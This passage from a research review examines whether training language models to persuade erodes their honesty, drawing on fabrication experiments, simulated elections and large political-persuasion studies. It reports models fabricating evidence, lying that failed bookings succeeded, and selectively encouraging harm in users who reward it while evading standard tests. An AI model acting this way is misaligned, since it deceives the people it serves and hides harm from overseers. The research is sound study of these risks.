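To separate deception from hallucination, the researchers collected 100 fabricated claims from each prosecutor at the start, middle and end of training, then asked the models whether each claim about the case was true. In the direct-ask version, the model saw the case and the evidence and answered outside the trial. In the in-role version, it saw the conversation up to just before the fabrication, when the judge interrupted with a question that it had to answer truthfully. A model that rejected a claim when asked directly was probably deceiving, while one that accepted it was probably hallucinating.

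The models accepted more fabrications as true when they were in role than when they answered outside the trial. Training also seems to have made them worse at recognising fabrications, since later versions of a model accepted more claims from the same set than earlier versions did. Yet it seems to have made the fabrications more blatant. They became easier to spot, and one model started citing surveillance cameras in historical trials.

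The second half of that is less certain because every claim in this test was false. A model that had merely drifted towards answering "true" to everything would have produced the same result. Mixing in true claims would have ruled this out.

Even so, the finding makes it harder to separate an assistant's honest mistakes from a campaign's inventions. Training a model for influence can apparently produce hallucinations too, and these favour the operator because the training rewarded them. Suppose the rival campaign's chatbot "believes" its $2,400 figure when an investigator questions it. The figure would then be a hallucination, but better search tools might not remove it, because the training would still reward alarming numbers.

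### Attempts to keep the prosecutor honest

Wei and colleagues first tried giving the models more guidance by defining all 42 strategies in the prompt and forbidding the 11 misaligned ones. In some runs, they also trained the model on 614 clean conversations before reinforcement learning began. These conversations came either from the model itself or from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. In other runs, they used the penalty of 0.3 per forbidden tactic. The table shows the change in the number of different forbidden tactics per game.

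| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt, before belief training | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Rules and the model's own clean examples, before belief training | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Rules and GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples, before belief training | −45.1% | −16.4% |
| Rules, after 200 steps with penalties | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| Rules and GPT-5.4-mini's examples, after 200 steps with penalties | −72.1% | −60.5% |

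Prompting and clean examples helped at first, but the benefit faded once the models were trained only to shift beliefs. Models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini still behaved somewhat better than the others. In an assault case from 1849, a model acting as prosecutor, with the full rules in its prompt, wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims. It then presented a threatening letter that was not in the evidence. It dated the letter 1 November and said it was written a week before the assault, which the charge dates to 3 November.

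The effect of penalties lasted better because they changed the training objective, but they also made the models less persuasive. With rules and penalties, the belief shift grew by 27.3% for Qwen3-4B and 26.0% for Qwen3-8B, compared with roughly 76% and 132% when the models were trained on belief shift alone. Starting from GPT-5.4-mini's examples raised the gains under penalties to 31.0% and 48.5%, and gave these small models a balance of persuasion and misconduct comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. When a Qwen3-4B prosecutor trained this way argued the stolen-clothes case again, without the note or the video, the stubborn juror still reached 0.82 in the second round and voted to convict.

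The penalties reduced coercive tactics more than distortive ones, but distortion is the bigger problem for political information. Voters will find it harder to dismiss an invented fact that they don't know is invented than a chatbot that tells them what to conclude.

If a model fabricates partly because it can't recognise fabrications, teaching it to recognise them might help. The researchers added a second training task in which the model sorted real evidence from fabrications. The task included accurate paraphrases and real items with one detail altered, so that the model couldn't rely on length or style. The model learned to sort them almost perfectly, yet the number of forbidden tactics per game hardly changed. The penalised models committed much less misconduct but improved little at spotting fabrications. Teaching a model to detect fabrications without changing its goal may therefore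 turn some hallucination into deception, because the model would keep making false claims that it could now identify as false.

All of these counts depend on the auditing model, which also played the juror. Doctoral students in computer science reviewed its verdicts on 30 conversations and agreed with 95% of them. This gives some reassurance, but people are more likely to agree with a verdict they are shown than to reach the same one independently. None of the 30 conversations came from a prosecutor trained on belief shift alone, the kind that produced the largest fabrication counts.

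### Simulated elections

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a task closer to politics and found a much smaller effect. They gave two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the biographies of real candidates for the US Congress. The models wrote one-paragraph campaign speeches, with instructions to be as compelling as possible while staying faithful to the biography. Twenty simulated voters, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, then chose between two speeches for the same candidate.

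The simpler training method kept the speech that most voters preferred and trained the model to produce more like it. The second method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the reasons voters gave. El and Zou ran parallel experiments on sales pitches and on social media posts about news articles. The table shows the share of texts with each problem, with the relative change from the untrained model in brackets.

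| Problem and model | Before training | Preferred texts | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election disinformation, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| Election disinformation, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Populist language in elections, Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| Populist language in elections, Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
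| Social media disinformation, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| Social media disinformation, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |

Qwen's 22.3% relative increase in election disinformation is an absolute rise of only 1.27 percentage points, or about 13 more speeches in every 1,024. The paper's abstract reports this increase alongside a 4.9% gain in vote share, but that gain came from a different model, Llama trained with text feedback. The Qwen model with the 22.3% increase won 52.4% of its contests against the untrained version, a gain of 2.4 points.

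"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o checked whether a speech contained numbers or quantitative claims that were missing from the biography, so the test would miss an invented endorsement and would flag a correct statistic taken from another source. It does catch real distortions, such as a social media post that raised a bombing's death toll from the reported 78 to 80.

Llama's social media posts are an important exception to the general trend. They won more likes from the simulated users after training, while disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with text feedback. The election results also differed from the trend when El and Zou changed the electorate. Their main set of voters had short character biographies, some taken from films. When they replaced these with demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income and so on), the trained speeches gained even more votes,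 yet the average change in election disinformation was zero. Populist language still rose by an average of 19.3%.

A model can learn to win more simulated votes without inventing more numbers, and whether it invents them depends partly on the audience. This fits the theory better than a simple rule that optimisation erodes honesty, because populist language sways some audiences.

It is less clear why the effect was so much larger in the trials. Wei and colleagues trained their models by trial and error over three-round conversations with a juror who accepted evidence as genuine. El and Zou trained theirs with one pass through a set of preferred paragraphs. Either difference could matter, and no experiment has varied them separately.

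El and Zou also tested whether the gains in simulation carried over to people, but they had people compare only the sales text, not the election speeches. Participants chose the trained model's product description over the original in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. When the researchers tried to repeat the election training on GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, its safeguards rejected the job. A campaign using an open model would not face these safeguards.

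### Training for approval

Researchers had already seen this kind of drift in models trained for approval. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained an early Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In a booking task, the model learned to say that a failed booking had gone through, because users who heard about the error gave bad ratings. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view they seemed to hold, however extreme.

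The most worrying result concerned a simulated therapy service. Only 2% of users would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, and the model learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation. It encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and treated everyone else properly. This would barely show in an average over all users, and standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly failed to detect it too.

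The attempted remedies had results similar to what Wei and colleagues found later. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it then started talking users out of booking. Adding ordinary safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. These were small models with simulated users, and they were trained to win approval rather than to change beliefs. A model that seeks approval will tend to confirm what a voter already thinks, while a campaign wants to change the voter's mind.

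The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues also trained for satisfaction. The correlation r in their Bullshit Index, BI = 1 − |r|, works as follows:

r = (m₁ − m₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here m₁ is the average probability that the model assigns to the statements it asserts, m₀ is the average for those it denies, σ is the standard deviation of all these probabilities, and q is the share of statements that it asserts. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 80% to five statements and 20% to five others. If it asserts only the likely ones, r is 0.6 / 0.3 × 0.5 = 1 and the index is 0. If it also asserts three of the unlikely ones, with its beliefs unchanged, m₁ falls to 0.575, r drops to 0.5 and the index rises to 0.5. The index is undefined for a model that asserts all ten, because there are no denials to compare.

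Liang and colleagues also estimated how much harm each kind of misleading talk did, by relating it to how well the customer's purchase suited them. Before training, paltering (making true but misleading statements) and unverified claims were about equally harmful. After training, paltering was the most harmful kind. Its estimated harm had nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the figure for unverified claims stayed near 0.55.

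The same training had much weaker effects on political prompts. Paltering rose by 4.1%, compared with 57.8% in the shop, and the largest increase was in vague phrases such as "many experts say". Adding a left- or right-leaning viewpoint to the prompt had a bigger effect without any training, raising the share of paltering answers from Llama-3.3-70b from 0 to 19%.

### Evidence that fits less well

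Most of these experiments used artificial audiences, but *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) measured attitude change in 835 Americans. Each participant read texts on ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico and enlarging the Supreme Court. The researchers started with a small Llama model whose tendency to refuse requests had been weakened. It still refused to write persuasively, so they trained it on text from conspiracy websites, and then on persuasive arguments. Finally, they used pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained the model to prefer the one that had changed earlier readers' views more.

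The average attitude change was 0.103 on the study's scale for the conspiracy-trained model and 0.178 after training on persuasive arguments. The last stage raised it only to 0.185, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4, now an old model, did no better than neutral text (0.055 against 0.056), even with a persuasive prompt and personal details about the reader.

This conflicts with Wei and colleagues on one point. Optimising for belief change made their prosecutors far more persuasive, while the closest equivalent here, the last training stage, had no detectable added effect. The difference in methods could explain this. The last stage reused arguments the model had already trained on, so the model may have had little left to learn, whereas the prosecutors could try new tactics and keep the ones that worked. Dalmiere and colleagues also point out that finding no difference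 doesn't prove the two stages equivalent.

Their study neither supports nor contradicts the others on honesty, because they didn't measure whether the texts were accurate. Their model would also have been an odd place to look for a decline in accuracy, since it had already trained on conspiracy theories.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that agents with an incentive to deceive did so 51% of the time before any extra training. Rewarding them for outcomes produced no clear increase. The estimates rose by up to 8 percentage points, but the uncertainty around them included zero, and the training was limited in scale. After some of the training, however, the lies succeeded more often, which a count of lies would not show. In one comparison, their success rate rose from 41% to 77%. It rose almost as much, to 76%, when the training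 was meant to encourage honesty.

Dishonesty therefore does not always increase. It seems to increase only when falsehoods persuade the listener and the model is trained long enough to learn that they do.

### What simulated voters and model judges leave open

Language models are poor stand-ins for people deciding whether to change their minds. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change it. The test used 3,016 pairs of replies, in which one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other hadn't. The models judged each reply as if they were the original poster and got 41% to 46% of them wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing.

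The researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 0.178, and GPT-4o-mini, which had simulated every voter in El and Zou's elections, scored lowest, at 0.079. Some of this disagreement may come from the people, since readers presumably react differently to the same reply and the forum attracts users who want to hear objections. But the models agreed with one another much more than with the humans, which suggests that they share a bias.

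Compared with people, the models gave too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to emotional appeals, so a persuader trained against them might learn to cite experts and documents more than it would with a human audience. The forensic examiner and bank records in the forgery case look like an example, although nobody has run the same training with human jurors to compare.

Models can also be easier to mislead than the people they simulate. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o answered 56% of a set of difficult test questions correctly, but only 27% after three rounds of misleading persuasion. A real voter can be stubborn, look a figure up, or stop reading. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrications in ways that their simulated users couldn't.

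Developers can make simulated listeners more realistic. Cheng and colleagues found that large models update their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires unless told otherwise, while people depart from it in systematic ways, such as clinging to what they already believed. The researchers prompted models to follow equations describing such habits, and small persuaders trained against this more varied audience changed beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only against Bayesian listeners. Developers can also build reward models from real people's reactions, as the large experiments on political issues did, but neither step would add a term for truth to the objective.

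Another weakness of model judges is that they find only what their instructions describe. Wei and colleagues could compare each claim with a complete list of evidence, and El and Zou could at least look for unfamiliar numbers. Judging whether an accurate statement misleads is much harder, and people don't agree on it. When Liang and colleagues asked human raters to label types of bullshit, agreement among them was between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance. The judge model matched the majority view fairly well, but that means less when the raters are so divided.

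Simulated audiences may still be relevant to real voters. They cost little and can be used repeatedly, so a campaign might well train its system on them. The system would then use the habits that had worked on the simulation in its conversations with voters. If the simulated voters had accepted every document as genuine, the system would cite invented documents to real voters too, whether or not these persuaded anyone.

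## Large experiments on political issues: persuasion, number of claims and accuracy

The training runs with prosecutors and candidates used simulated audiences. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports three experiments that measured how much models persuaded real people and checked the claims the models made. The experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues.

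Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after a typed conversation with a model that argued for it. Effects are measured against a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants had to stay for only two exchanges to be paid, but conversations lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes on average. The average set-up raised agreement by 9.4 percentage points. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 raised agreement by 2.9 and 3.6 points more, respectively, than 200-word messages written by the same models.

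### Sending the best of twelve replies

The researchers built their reward model by training a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations. At each turn, the reward model picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive, from 12 candidates in the second experiment and 20 in the third. The persuading model itself did not change, unlike the Old Bailey prosecutors.

The gain from this method depends on how much the drafts differ. If their persuasiveness followed a bell curve and the reward model ranked them perfectly, the best of 12 would on average be 1.63 standard deviations more persuasive than a typical draft, and the best of 20 would be 1.87 more persuasive. Each extra draft therefore adds less, and choosing among 12 nearly identical drafts adds almost nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that this is why the method helped open Llama models much more than commercial ones,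 whose replies are probably more uniform.

The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, in this case about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This training raised persuasion by only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance.

The table compares the main gains with the effects they started from, most of which Hackenburg and colleagues give in the accepted manuscript.

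| Change | Gain (pp) | Effect without it (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open Llama models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Ten times the training compute (projected) | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| A hundred times the training compute (projected) | 3.19 | 10.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 8.6 |

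The last row compares the versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and March 2025, which the researchers believe are the same size. The difference between them was larger than the projected gain from training a model with a hundred times the computing power, though the projection is uncertain at that scale. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed. Bigger models were reliably more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training, but they found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among commercial models, which each developer had trained by its own methods.

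The reward model also raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest models in the study, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore get close to the persuasiveness of the commercial models of the time without using one or being subject to its safeguards.

Personalisation had the smallest effect of the factors listed, and no method of personalising added more than a point. The personal information included people's initial views and their explanations of those views, and in some set-ups also their age, ideology and party. This result counts against the widespread fear of messages tailored from personal data. However, any chatbot already adapts to what a person tells it in the conversation, and the experiments tested only what the additional information contributes.

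### More claims, more persuasion

In each conversation the model also received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, describe what other people think, or draw out the person's views at length before arguing (deep canvassing). The *information prompt*, which told it to give plenty of facts and evidence, was the most persuasive, with an effect of 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Deep canvassing and moral appeals were less persuasive than the basic prompt.

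To explain the result, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, its *claim density*. Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive (correlation 0.76), and each extra claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts.

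The correlation is uncertain. It rests on averages for eight prompts in each part of the study, and its 95% interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from 0.05 to 0.99. The estimate of 0.30 points per claim is more precise, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.38. But the researchers randomly assigned prompts, not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also change the length and tone of a reply.

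Some of the gains also seem too large to be explained by the number of claims. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. Unless the claims it favoured were far more effective than average, most of the gain came from something other than the number of claims. Across all the set-ups, the researchers estimate that claim density accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasion, and for 75% among commercial models.

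A later American study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), casts more doubt on the information prompt. It reused the prompt with newer models on two issues, the federal minimum wage and college tuition rates for illegal immigrants, and found no overall advantage over simply telling a model to persuade. In the second experiment, the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but lowered GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. (These points measure changes in the share of people taking the chatbot's side, so they aren't comparable with points of agreement.) GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop in the first experiment.

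Chen and colleagues also had a model rate how prominent various tactics were in 4,790 conversations. The prominence of sources and numbers had no association with persuasion. Urging people to do something practical, such as calling their state representative, had the strongest association, but this may be because chatbots suggested it mainly to people who already seemed to be changing their minds. The model also rated the use of evidence from 1 to 5 rather than counting claims. Still, it now looks unlikely that asking any model for more facts will make it more persuasive.

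### What happened to accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the 2025 experiments. GPT-4o picked out the claims, and a version of it with web search scored each one from 0 to 100, with anything above 50 counting as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers also reviewed 198 messages, and their results correlated with the automated ones at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. But all 198 messages came from the August 2024 GPT-4o, so this comparison is weaker evidence that the method works on the models that made the most errors. The method also judges claims one at a time, so it would miss paltering, which is the use of true statements to mislead.

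The checker rated 81% of claims as accurate, but the share was lower in many of the most persuasive set-ups. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, it fell from 78% with other prompts to 62% with the information prompt. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. GPT-4.5 also made more inaccurate claims than GPT-3.5, a model more than two years older.

| Change | Persuasion (pp) | Claims rated accurate (pp) |
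|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Reward model, open Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open Llama models | +0.26 (may be chance) | +4.89 |
| Instruction to use fabricated information, Llama-3.1-405B | −0.73 (may be chance) | −2.51 |

The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined everything that worked. A statistical model predicted from each set-up how persuasive its conversations would be, and they looked at the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These raised agreement by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained 22.1 claims each, compared with an average of 5.6, and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. (That average is a little lower than the 19% for all claims together, presumably because conversations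 full of claims weigh more in the total.)

Multiplying those averages suggests that the most persuasive conversations each contained roughly six to seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation. They also contained more than three times as many accurate claims as an average conversation. Someone who had one of these conversations probably learned more true things and more false things than someone who had an average one, with no obvious way to tell which were which.

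### Whether the false claims did the persuading

Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the inaccuracy was a by-product of making many claims, rather than the reason the models changed minds. On this account, making many claims persuades people, and a model that has to produce many claims gets more of them wrong. If a campaign instructs its chatbot to give 25 facts about the tax plan, the chatbot may soon run out of facts it can state accurately.

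For an extra group in the second experiment, the researchers explicitly told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information. The model made more inaccurate claims than it did with the ordinary information prompt but was no more persuasive, and the estimated difference in persuasion was slightly negative.

This was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points, or one more false claim in every four conversations of ten claims each. Even if a false claim moved people a full point more than a true one, the average effect would have risen by only 0.25 points. The experiment couldn't have ruled out an increase that small, since the reported p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −1.7 to +0.3 points.

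The other piece of evidence covers every set-up. For each one, the researchers related the average change in attitude to the numbers of claims, in effect fitting

change = a + b × T + c × F

where T is the total number of claims and F the number of inaccurate ones. An accurate claim then adds b to the change in attitude and an inaccurate claim adds b + c. If falsehoods had a special power to persuade, c would be positive. In none of the experiments was it significantly so. This is better evidence than the fabrication test because it uses far more data, but T and F tend to rise together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Nor did anyone assign the number of false claims at random.

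If c is zero, a false claim moves people exactly as much as a true one, so false claims can still do harm. Optimising for influence would then favour neither, and the system would use whichever was easier to produce. On the by-product account, then, an operator can get falsehoods without wanting them, and has no motive to remove them. The account does suggest that a truth constraint might reduce a campaign's influence only a little, as long as the model can find accurate claims to replace the false ones. Experiments that assign models to argue for falsehoods test the harder case, in which few accurate replacements exist.

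The Old Bailey prosecutors seem to be a counterexample, since their fabrications rose steeply as they became more persuasive. But each had a short, fixed list of real evidence and a juror who had been told to trust everything presented. A model arguing about housing or immigration has an almost unlimited supply of true material, so it may have less to gain from fabrication.

Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points and left persuasion about the same, which shows that the two don't have to trade off. The researchers don't explain why accuracy rose. Many of the examples came from GPT-4o, so the Llama models may have learned to imitate a more accurate model. As far as the data can show, the reward model increased persuasion equally with or without fine-tuning. If the effects of the two methods on accuracy also add up, a Llama model with both would be about 2.6 points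 more persuasive and about 2.7 points more accurate than the original.

These experiments don't show whether the false claims were deception or hallucination, because nobody asked the models afterwards whether they accepted what they had written. The by-product explanation fits hallucination better. In the group told to fabricate, at least some of the false claims were presumably deception.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

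If the number of claims matters most, a model should be more persuasive than even very good human persuaders, because it writes faster. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four studies with 6,923 participants, who weren't told whether they were chatting with a person or a model. In the first three studies, the models used the information prompt and the conversations covered ten UK policies. The fourth study was about giving to charity.

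| Human persuaders | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Four of the 56 debaters were world champions, and all had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid time to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still beat them by 4.6 points. Pooling the first two studies in one model gives a lead of 6.0 points. No individual human persuader in those two studies had an estimated effect as large as AI's average.

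For the second study, 43 of the debaters returned and trained with a tool based on the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its prompt, see how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims. Their persuasive effect rose by an estimated 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

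The researchers then slowed the AI down. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. In the new condition, software delayed the AI's replies by about 92 seconds and the prompt asked for shorter ones. Because models follow word limits loosely, the researchers reset the requested length every day:

ℓ = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

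Here E is the average length they wanted, p the share of the data already collected, and M the AI's average length so far. If they wanted 51 words and the AI had averaged 57 over the first half of the data, they would next ask for (51 − 0.5 × 57) / (1 − 0.5) = 45 words.

When the AI was limited to human speed and length, it did as well as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation.

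This is stronger evidence than the correlations from 2025, since the researchers changed the AI's output directly and assigned the slow version at random. But cutting a reply from 294 words to 55 removes explanations and examples along with claims, and a long delay may annoy people, so the comparison shows that output matters but not which part of it. The researchers report that the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words when they put both in the same statistical model. They also found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders who made the same number of claims.

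Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points per claim, a little over half the rate in the 2025 study. The models and issues differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a campaign gains less from each claim as it adds more.

### What listeners notice

When an AI system is optimised for influence, the listener's suspicion is the only check on lying, and it barely worked in these conversations. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to the listener's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship). People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

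The same data fit the by-product account, but they also suggest that false claims helped to persuade. Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. If false claims had done nothing, counting only the accurate ones should have given the better prediction. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that persuasion seems to depend on how many claims a persuader makes, whether or not they are true. This conclusion rests on only 13 averages. Also, people in ordinary life can look things up or hear from the other side, but the participants had little reason to do either.

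Chatbots persuade people less when people are told what the chatbot is for. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 people in the UK talked with GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, which used the same information prompt. Agreement rose by 12.6 points with no label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. The label made no real difference, and nearly everyone had already realised they were talking to an AI. When participants also read the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its goal, agreement rose by only 6.3 points.

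Economic models of persuasion predict this sort of discounting, although a fully wary listener would discount more. But knowing a speaker's motive lowers trust in all of the speaker's claims without helping people identify the false ones. About 95% of the chatbot's claims in that last group were accurate, so people who read the instructions were mostly resisting true statements.

### How long the change lasts

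In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. To follow up the contest with human persuaders, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

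So the effect seems to fade quickly at first and more slowly later. An effect that shrank by 60% every month would fall to about 1% of its original size after five months, but AI's effect was still at 14% after a median of ten months. The 60% and 14% figures come from different studies with different models, and the researchers hadn't planned the second follow-up in advance, so the exact shape of the decline is a guess. The lasting effect suggests that participants weren't merely telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since people doing that would be unlikely to repeat it most of a year later.

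Timing would matter a good deal to a campaign, because a conversation in the last week before a vote might keep much of its effect until polling day, while one held the previous winter would keep very little unless something reinforced it. These studies didn't test repeated conversations with a persuader on the same issue, so they can't show whether further conversations would rebuild the effect. In the one test of behaviour, Claude Opus 4.6 was better than the canvassers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, but this effect didn't last either. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

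### Which findings hold for newer models

Newer models have replaced all those in the 2025 study and most or all of those in the 2026 study, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The basic finding has held with each generation of models, and a short conversation can shift political attitudes by around ten points. Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with ordinary campaigning. On the tuition issue, chatbots from mid-2025 raised support by 20.3 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5.

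The loss of accuracy is the finding most in doubt. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran the 2025 fact-checking procedure on GPT-5.6-terra's 12,681 claims, it rated 95.7% as accurate, compared with 62% for the March 2025 GPT-4o with the same prompt. More than half of the claims that failed scored exactly 50, on the borderline. The lowest accuracy on any of the 60 issues was 83.5%. The new model also made 2.01 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in the 2025 study, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that newer models may supply more information without becoming less accurate.

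That comparison somewhat favours the new model, because the 0.70 is an average over all eight prompts. With the information prompt alone, the old GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, while GPT-5.6-terra made between eight and nine, in shorter conversations. The experiment didn't test GPT-5.6-terra at the density of claims at which GPT-4o's accuracy fell so far. It also used only one prompt for the new model, so it can't show whether a different prompt would have made the model even more accurate. In the contest with debaters, where AI averaged about 37 claims, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

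Most likely, the trade-off was partly a weakness of particular models, and better models make fewer mistakes when asked for a lot of facts, as the by-product account would predict. This is less reassuring about models trained directly to change beliefs, because the newer experiments used commercial models with a prompt and did not optimise any of them for persuasion. The reward-model result, a gain in persuasion with a small loss of accuracy, is still based on models from 2025 and earlier, as are the estimates for model size and personalisation.

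All of these experiments also paid people to engage with a political argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion by a chatbot that people used for everyday tasks. Eight weeks of use moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation.

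## Whether honest persuasion works as well as dishonest persuasion

A campaign might let its chatbot lie because its case is false and accurate evidence doesn't support it, or because its case is arguable but would be more persuasive with a few made-up claims. The large political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues mostly bear on the second situation, because they concerned policies, and a model can usually find true evidence for either side of a policy. Four experiments in 2026 examined the first situation by having models defend conspiracy theories.

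### Conspiracy theories argued both ways

Across the four experiments, 3,996 Americans each talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Common choices were the assassination of President Kennedy, the 9/11 attacks, the origin of COVID-19, election fraud and the drug industry. In the first three experiments, a second model screened people's descriptions of their theory and asked anyone who sounded certain either way to try again. Participants then rated their confidence that the theory was true from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. Each person was randomly assigned a model that argued either for or against the theory. After up to ten messages, they rated their confidence again.

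The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had trained to stop refusing requests. The prompt allowed it to lie and invent evidence whether it was promoting a conspiracy theory or debunking one. Conversations promoting a theory raised belief by 13.6 points on average, and conversations debunking one lowered it by 12.1. The standard GPT-4o produced similar results with the same instructions, so OpenAI's safeguards didn't stop it from promoting conspiracy theories when a prompt told it to.

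It is less certain that promotion and debunking were equally powerful. These experiments had no group that talked to a neutral model, so the two figures measure change from people's own starting points. If thinking about a conspiracy theory lowered belief by 2 points by itself, promotion would have added 15.6 points and debunking would have removed only 10.1. The 25.7-point gap between them is more certain because it compares two randomly assigned groups.

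The averages also hide that debunking produced more very large changes in belief, in which someone went from unsure to nearly certain that the theory was false. The researchers suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing lasting or consequential changes of mind, but they didn't test this.

In all three experiments, debunking was less effective relative to promotion among participants who were generally inclined to believe in conspiracies. How much participants trusted AI beforehand made no consistent difference. Belief in other conspiracy theories also rose slightly after promotion and fell slightly after debunking.

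### What the truth constraint changed

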